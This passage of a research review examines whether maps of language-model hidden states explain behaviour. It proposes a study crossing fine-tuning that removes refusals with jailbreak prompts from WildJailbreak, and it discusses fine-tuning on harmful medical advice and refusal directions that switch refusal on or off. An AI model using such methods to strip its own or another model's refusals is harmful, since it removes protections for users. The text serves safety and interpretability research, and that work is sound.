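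The falls in accuracy seem to be percentages of each model's original score. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. A model that drops from 80% to 25% loses 69% of its accuracy, and one that drops from 46% to 25% loses 46%. Removing the hubs probably reduced every model to chance accuracy, with larger models falling further because they started with higher scores. In the opposite test, removing the 10% of neurons with the weakest connections lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 2.9%.

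These experiments show that the network is better than activity alone at identifying neurons the model can't do without. They don't show that the links matter, because setting a neuron to zero removes its activity along with its correlations. Setting a neuron to zero can also be a very large change if its usual value is far from zero, as it may be for the outlier dimensions discussed earlier. Setting each neuron to its average would be a gentler test. Zheng and colleagues call the results evidence that models use their topology, but they say they haven't examined communities or small-world structure, and that it's an open question whether such properties play a causal role.

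The study identified the hubs from average networks, and nearly 40 neurons were hubs for every text examined. Because these neurons are hubs regardless of the text, they can't by themselves explain why a model answers one prompt and refuses another. They could help explain the effects of fine-tuning if training changed which neurons are hubs, but the study doesn't compare models before and after fine-tuning.

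### Word associations and hidden states

If a map of inputs reflects how a model uses words, words that lie close together on the map should also be associated in what the model writes. *From Associations to Activations* tested this in eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common nouns and over 17.5 million trials.

In one task, the model saw a word and chose the two most related words from a list of 16. The lists covered the whole vocabulary, so every other word appeared with it once. In the second task, the model freely named five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per word. They treated two words as similar in behaviour if they had drawn similar responses, then used RSA to compare these similarities with those of the hidden states. These are the average correlations over all models and layers:

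| Compared with the model's hidden states | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the other models' hidden states | 0.74 |
| The model's own choices from lists | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 is substantial for a measure based only on the model's answers. Local agreement was also far better than chance. On average, one of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states was also among its five nearest in the choice task, compared with about one in 1,000 for unrelated maps.

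Other models' hidden states predicted a model's map much better than its own behaviour did. Most of what the choices reveal may therefore be structure that all these models share, presumably because they learned from similar text. To check whether the choices also reveal anything specific to the model, the researchers predicted similarities between words they had left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together explained 56.9% of the variation, and adding the choice task improved this by only about 2 percentage points. The gain was much larger in a few cases, such as about 16 points for Gemma 2 9B when the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences.

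The link between map and behaviour also depends on which behaviour one measures. Both tasks tested the same models with the same words, but free association correlated with the map less than half as strongly as the other task did. The researchers attribute this to sparse data, because free answers vary so widely that two cue words rarely share many responses. So a weak correlation could come from a noisy test of behaviour, even if the model relies heavily on the map.

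The researchers say that their analyses are correlational. They suggest changing or removing particular parts of the hidden states and checking whether the associations shift as expected. Their comparison is also between words within one unmodified model, so it does not test whether words that swap neighbours during fine-tuning also swap associations. The same two tasks could test this fairly easily.

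### Which maps have causal support

The causal evidence is strongest for directions in the hidden states, since adding or removing one can switch refusal on or off. It is also good for some networks of model parts. Intervening on the neuron groups of Shilov and colleagues or the feature groups of Deng, Hu and colleagues changed specific outputs in ways that fit the groups' apparent roles. Such specific changes are more informative than a collapse to guessing, because damage to many different parts of a model could cause that collapse.

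| Map | Intervention | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directions | Adding or removing a direction | Strong for refusal and some personas |
| Small groups of neurons or features | Removing or amplifying a group | Good for specific outputs |
| Networks of correlated neurons | Setting hubs to zero | Good for the hubs, none for the links |
| Communities of modules | Training one community | None, as random modules did equally well |
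| Neighbour networks, density-peak maps and Mapper graphs | No direct test of the groups | Correlation only |
| Barcodes | No direct test of the shape | Correlation only |

The maps that best show whether inputs have regrouped therefore have the least evidence of a causal link to behaviour. The adversarial examples of Durrani and colleagues and the word grids of Park and colleagues offer some indirect evidence, but Durrani and colleagues changed the text, and neither experiment tested whether an input's neighbours affect what the model does with it.

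There is reason to doubt that a prompt's neighbours on the map affect the model's behaviour, because a language model normally processes each prompt separately, without using the hidden states of other prompts. Neighbours can still be informative, since later layers tend to treat similar vectors similarly, but the cause must lie in the prompt's own position and in how later layers respond to it. Regrouping suggests that the model has begun to emphasise different properties of its inputs, which changes its behaviour only if later layers use those properties.

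## What a fair test of these views would need

Most experiments on these views change only the weights or only the prompts, and few include a harmless change of the same size for comparison. A fair test would change both weights and prompts in one study and follow the same prompts throughout. The design proposed below combines methods researchers have already used separately and builds on a recent attempt to set standards for such comparisons.

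### A worked case with a placebo

Studying a fine-tuned model alone can't show what training changed, because anything found there may already have been in the base model. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, therefore propose ten standards for explaining a shift in behaviour. Seven apply directly to maps. Researchers should measure both models on the same prompts, find where in the network they differ, and check that the difference accompanies the change in behaviour. They should also check that the result persists after rewording and retraining, exceeds the effect of a placebo (similar training without the harmful content), and is supported by interventions on the model. They should use copies saved during training to find when the change began. The other three standards concern mitigation, documentation and clear reporting.

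The main example is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a 24-layer chat model, fine-tuned with LoRA on bad medical advice. On 93 descriptions of urgent symptoms, the share of answers recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. In a placebo model trained the same way on correct advice, the share was 36.6%, not significantly different from the original, so the drop came from the bad advice and not from fine-tuning in general.

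On 150 medical prompts, CKA between the original and fine-tuned models stayed high in the early layers and was lowest at layer 22. The pattern of divergence across layers correlated at 0.99 with the pattern for paraphrased prompts, and was equally stable across three training seeds.

The profile is clearly reproducible, but it is weak evidence about whether prompts kept the same neighbours. The paper describes CKA both as computed across the 150 prompts and as averaged over prompts. If it was computed across prompts, the sample is small, since two unrelated sets of 150 hidden states with 896 numbers each would have a standard CKA of about 0.86. If it was averaged over prompts, the score compares the tokens within each prompt, so it can't show whether the prompts kept their neighbours.

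The location of the largest change also depends on the method. In three larger models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, CKA was lowest at the last layer because a few dimensions with very large values dominated the score. When Ciaperoni and colleagues standardised every dimension before computing CKA, the minimum in Llama 3.1 8B moved to layer 13 of 32.

To test whether layer 22 mattered in the small model, they replaced its hidden states in one model with those from another while the model wrote its answer:

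| Model that wrote the answer | Source of the layer-22 hidden states | Urgent care before | Urgent care after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on bad advice | Original | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| Original | Trained on bad advice | 29.0% | 10.8% |
| Placebo | Original | 36.6% | 28.0% (not significant) |

They conclude that layer 22 is causally involved in this shift. In all three rows, the rate moved towards that of the model that supplied the hidden states, but this would happen at almost any layer near the output, because only two layers remain to change the result. Their control was layer 3, where the replacement had no significant effect, but a layer closer to layer 22 would have been a harder test.

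### Base and fine-tuned models compared as networks

Several other studies from 2026 cover parts of the design. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) examines mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. It links experts that are often active together, keeps the strongest 10% of links, and uses Louvain to find communities at different stages of further training. Its nodes are experts, so the communities don't show which prompts regrouped. It also scores agreement with normalised mutual information, which doesn't correct for chance as the adjusted Rand index (ARI) does.

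Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning on helpful answers, harmless answers or both. They computed barcodes from the same prompts at each stage and found that these changed most in the earliest steps. The entropy of the cluster bars fell in the three models that started without instruction training and rose in Phi-3-mini, which had already been instruction-trained.

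Malhotra and colleagues attribute this contrast to the models' starting states, but Phi-3-mini was the only instruction-tuned model, so something else particular to it could be the cause. The entropy is also close to its maximum, which is ln 159, or 5.07, because each barcode came from 160 points and so had 159 finite cluster bars. They report that a random Gaussian cloud of the same size has an entropy of about 5.07, close to the values after fine-tuning. The random cloud also has about 238 loops, so a barcode with many loops isn't by itself evidence of meaningful structure.

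The study closest to the proposed comparison concerns proteins. In *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained, fully fine-tuned and LoRA-tuned models that read amino-acid sequences as text, using held-out sequences and three seeds. At each layer they calculated CKA and predicted each protein's properties from its ten nearest neighbours. Early layers usually changed little, while middle and late layers changed more, though less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The neighbour test shows whether proteins with similar properties lie close together, but not whether each protein keeps the same neighbours after fine-tuning.

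Yan and colleagues traced individual prompts between two Mapper graphs, but both graphs came from fine-tuned models. None of these studies follows the links between prompts from a base language model to its fine-tuned version and also controls for harmless training.

### Crossing training with attacks

The proposed study could use an open chat model such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as its base model. Its data could be 4,000 requests from WildJailbreak that have both a direct and an adversarial version, with 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests on each of eight subjects.

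Fine-tuning would teach the model to answer harmful requests on four of the subjects and keep refusing them on the other four. It might explain how to break into a bank account but still refuse to help steal a rose bush. Harmful requests on the first four subjects would then get the same kind of answer as harmless ones. If the model's representations are grouped by the kind of answer it gives, those requests should move in among the harmless ones. If the original grouping persists, they should stay with the other harmful requests. Training the model to answer everything would remove this contrast, because every request would get the same kind of answer.

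The basic design tests both the base and the fine-tuned model on clean and adversarial versions of every request. Comparing the two models on clean prompts measures the effect of training, and comparing clean with adversarial prompts in the base model measures the effect of the attack. Adding the fine-tuned model's results on adversarial prompts shows whether training makes attacks more disruptive. If clean and adversarial prompts share 60% of their links in the base model but only 40% in the fine-tuned one, training probably does make attacks more disruptive.

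Four controls would make these comparisons fairer:

| Control | Example | False conclusion it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless text of equal length in the same place | A neutral story around the request | That an attack caused a change that any long addition would cause |
| A harmless instruction in the same place | "Answer in the voice of a sea captain" | That the model represents an attack, when it only represents an extra instruction |
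| Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data | Ordinary answers to harmless requests on the same subjects | That harmful content caused a change that any fine-tuning would cause |
| Repeated runs with new seeds | Five runs on each dataset | That a difference between two runs came from their data |

For indirect prompt injections, a good harmless instruction might be a recipe, which has steps for a reader to follow but isn't meant to hijack the model.

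Malhotra and colleagues' results show why the harmless training matters. During the early burst of change, they couldn't distinguish the barcodes of models trained to be helpful, harmless or both. Even later, the three kinds of training moved the barcode statistics in similar directions. Anyone who compared only one of these models with its base would probably credit its particular data with changes that all three datasets caused.

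A fair test also has to compare the placebo directly with the original model. In another test, Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to descriptions of urgent symptoms. This significantly increased urgent-care recommendations in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in a version trained on bad medical advice or in the placebo, a version trained on creative writing. They conclude that the medical training isn't the specific cause of the lost sensitivity to the wording. But the 95% confidence interval for the placebo runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 12.9, so it may not have lost any sensitivity. Testing whether the effect differed between the placebo and the original would have been more informative than finding it significant in one and not the other.

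The study needs 44 sets of hidden states, one for each of four prompt versions in each of 11 models (the base model, five harmful runs and five harmless runs). With 4,000 prompts per set, 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer, the sets would take up about 46 gigabytes, which is manageable for a small research group.

### From labels to networks

In a fair test, researchers would label each request by subject and harmfulness before anyone sees a map. They would also set a rule for deciding whether an answer complies or refuses, then apply it to every model's answers. On prompts without adversarial input, the base model will refuse nearly all harmful requests and comply with nearly all harmless ones, so those prompts alone can't show whether the map reflects harmfulness or the model's answer. Labels for length and opening words would help detect superficial groupings.

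**2. Extract the hidden states.** The prompts must be absent from the training data. *AIM* (2026) found that, in models that process images as well as text, clusters based on a person's identity formed only for images used in fine-tuning. On new images, agreement with the identity labels dropped substantially. The proposed study would end every prompt with the same tokens and record the last token's hidden state at every layer. It would also record the average hidden state over the request's own tokens, since the last token can miss structure.

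**3. Build the networks.** The test would subtract the average hidden state, then link each prompt to its k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, for k = 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. All these values are below 250, the number of requests with the same subject and harmfulness. One value, perhaps k = 20, should be chosen in advance as the main one, with the rest as checks. Every network needs a second version built from standardised hidden states, because standardisation moved the CKA minimum a long way in Llama 3.1 8B.

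The main measures are edge overlap between networks and the ARI between communities and each label. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) follows the neighbours of a fixed random set of up to 500 inputs, which would save computation in a larger study. To compare shape, one could count the loops in barcodes made from equal numbers of points. To test the view that changes run along a few directions, one would find the five directions that account for the most movement in half of the prompts, then measure their share of the squared movement in the other half.

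### Baselines for each measure

A split-half baseline shows how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. One divides the 4,000 requests at random, keeps all versions of a request in the same half, and calculates every measure separately in each half. Halving k as well keeps the neighbourhoods about the same size. For barcodes, an attack has to produce a larger difference than the one between two halves of the clean prompts. The halves shouldn't overlap, because Malhotra and colleagues found that treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent greatly exaggerated statistical significance.

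A permuted-label baseline shows whether communities match a label better than chance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffled its task labels 10,000 times to test whether tasks from the same domain used more of the same neurons. The same method would work for subject and harmfulness, but if harmful requests tend to be longer, communities that reflect only length could match harmfulness better than chance. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length would prevent this.

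A test that uses the ARI also needs repeated runs of the community algorithm on the same network. When *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ran Louvain with ten seeds on an unchanged network of GPT-2's attention heads, the first grouping had an average ARI of 0.84 with the other nine and a minimum of 0.67. An ARI of 0.8 between a base and a fine-tuned model could therefore occur even if no communities changed.

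The between-seed baseline matters most for judging the effect of the training data. Suppose each fine-tuned model shares 45% of its links with the base model, and two runs on harmful data share 70% with each other, as do two runs on harmless data. If a harmful and a harmless run share 68%, then fine-tuning changed the map a lot but the harmful content hardly mattered. If they share only 50%, the content mattered much more.

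One can test such a difference by reassigning the runs to the two datasets in every possible way and counting how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Three runs on each dataset can be divided in only ten distinct ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. Five runs on each can be divided in 126 ways, which lowers the minimum to about 0.008. Malhotra and colleagues used three seeds for each of three kinds of training and report a minimum p-value of about 0.0006. But their statistic doesn't change when the three groups swap names, so the true minimum is about 0.004.

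Testing every layer also makes false positives more likely. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) ran 5,000 permutations and used a standard correction for testing 32 layers. With only 126 possible divisions, an effect would pass that correction only if at least six layers reached the minimum p-value. A better method would be to record the largest difference across layers for each division and compare the maximum for the real division with those values.

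### Undoing movement or regrouping

These measures would flag some layers, and the last step is to intervene on them. Replacing a whole hidden state, as in the medical example, reverses movement and regrouping together, but one can separate them. If hᵢ is the hidden state of prompt i before training and hᵢ′ the one after, the change is

hᵢ′ − hᵢ = m + dᵢ

where m is the average change over all prompts and dᵢ is the rest of the change for prompt i. Subtracting m from every hᵢ′ undoes the shared movement and leaves all the new neighbours in place. Subtracting dᵢ instead gives hᵢ + m, which is the old map shifted by a constant, so every prompt gets its old neighbours back.

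In the regrouping of the four requests about bank accounts and rose bushes, the average change along the harm coordinate is +2.5. The harmful requests change by 2.5 more than that average, and the harmless ones by 2.5 less. Subtracting the average change from every request leaves the gap between harmful and harmless requests at 6. Subtracting each request's deviation from that average returns the gap to 1, and each request's nearest neighbour is again the one on the same subject.

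In the proposed study, one would subtract m and dᵢ separately in a flagged layer while the fine-tuned model reads the prompt, then check whether it refuses the harmful requests it had learned to answer. If subtracting m is enough, the neighbours probably didn't matter. If only subtracting dᵢ works, the behaviour depends on changes that differ between prompts. That would be much more direct evidence than existing maps provide, but it wouldn't prove that regrouping was responsible, because some prompt-specific changes leave the neighbours the same. A rotation shared by all prompts would also end up in dᵢ, so one should estimate and remove it first. The same calculation works for attacks, with the clean and attacked versions of a request in place of the two models.

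The intervention needs controls too. One could subtract another prompt's dᵢ, or intervene a few layers earlier or later. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) ran a similar check when comparing base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that contradict what the models learned in training. It removed five selected attention heads, then ten random sets of five from the same half of the network. In the base version of Gemma, removing one selected set changed the study's main score by −0.83, while removing the random sets changed it by an average of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.03. In the base version of Llama, removing the set that works in the opposite direction changed the score by +0.08, while the random sets averaged 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Compared with the random sets, the Gemma result is strong and this Llama result is doubtful.

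### What each view predicts

In the table below, "answer" means the fine-tuned model's answer to a clean prompt. These answers are the fixed labels for every map. The first two views are about training, the third is about attacks, and the fourth is about both.

| Measure | Fine-tuning leaves the map in place | Fine-tuning regroups the map | Attacks simplify the shape | The shift runs along a few directions |
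| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge overlap | Between base and fine-tuned models, nearly as high as between seeds until the last layers | Clearly lower than between seeds from the middle layers on | No prediction | Under attack, falls mostly for harmful requests |
| ARI with subject | Unchanged by training | Falls after training | No firm prediction | Stays the same or rises under attack |
| ARI with harmfulness | Unchanged by training | Falls after harmful training | No firm prediction | Falls under attack |
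| ARI with answer | Changes only in the last layers | Rises after harmful training, but not after harmless training | No prediction | No firm prediction |
| Number of loops | Unchanged by training | No prediction | Lower under attack than with either harmless addition | No change from a constant shift |
| Share of movement along five directions | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Most of the movement, on new prompts |
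| Intervention | Undoing changes in the middle layers has little effect | Subtracting dᵢ restores refusals, but subtracting m doesn't | No prediction | Reversing movement along the five directions restores refusals |
| Evidence against the view | Most links change by the middle layers, while different seeds still agree | The map matches the new answers no better than after harmless training | Harmless instructions reduce loops as much as attacks do | The five directions account for little of the movement, or reversing them doesn't restore refusals |

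The first two views make opposite predictions, so the study should weaken at least one of them, though each might hold for different layers or prompts. The other two could both be right, since prompts can move mostly along a few directions and still form a cloud with fewer loops. Testing the claim about loops would require several model families, with layers spread over the full depth of each, because Fay and colleagues found exceptions in two of their six models.
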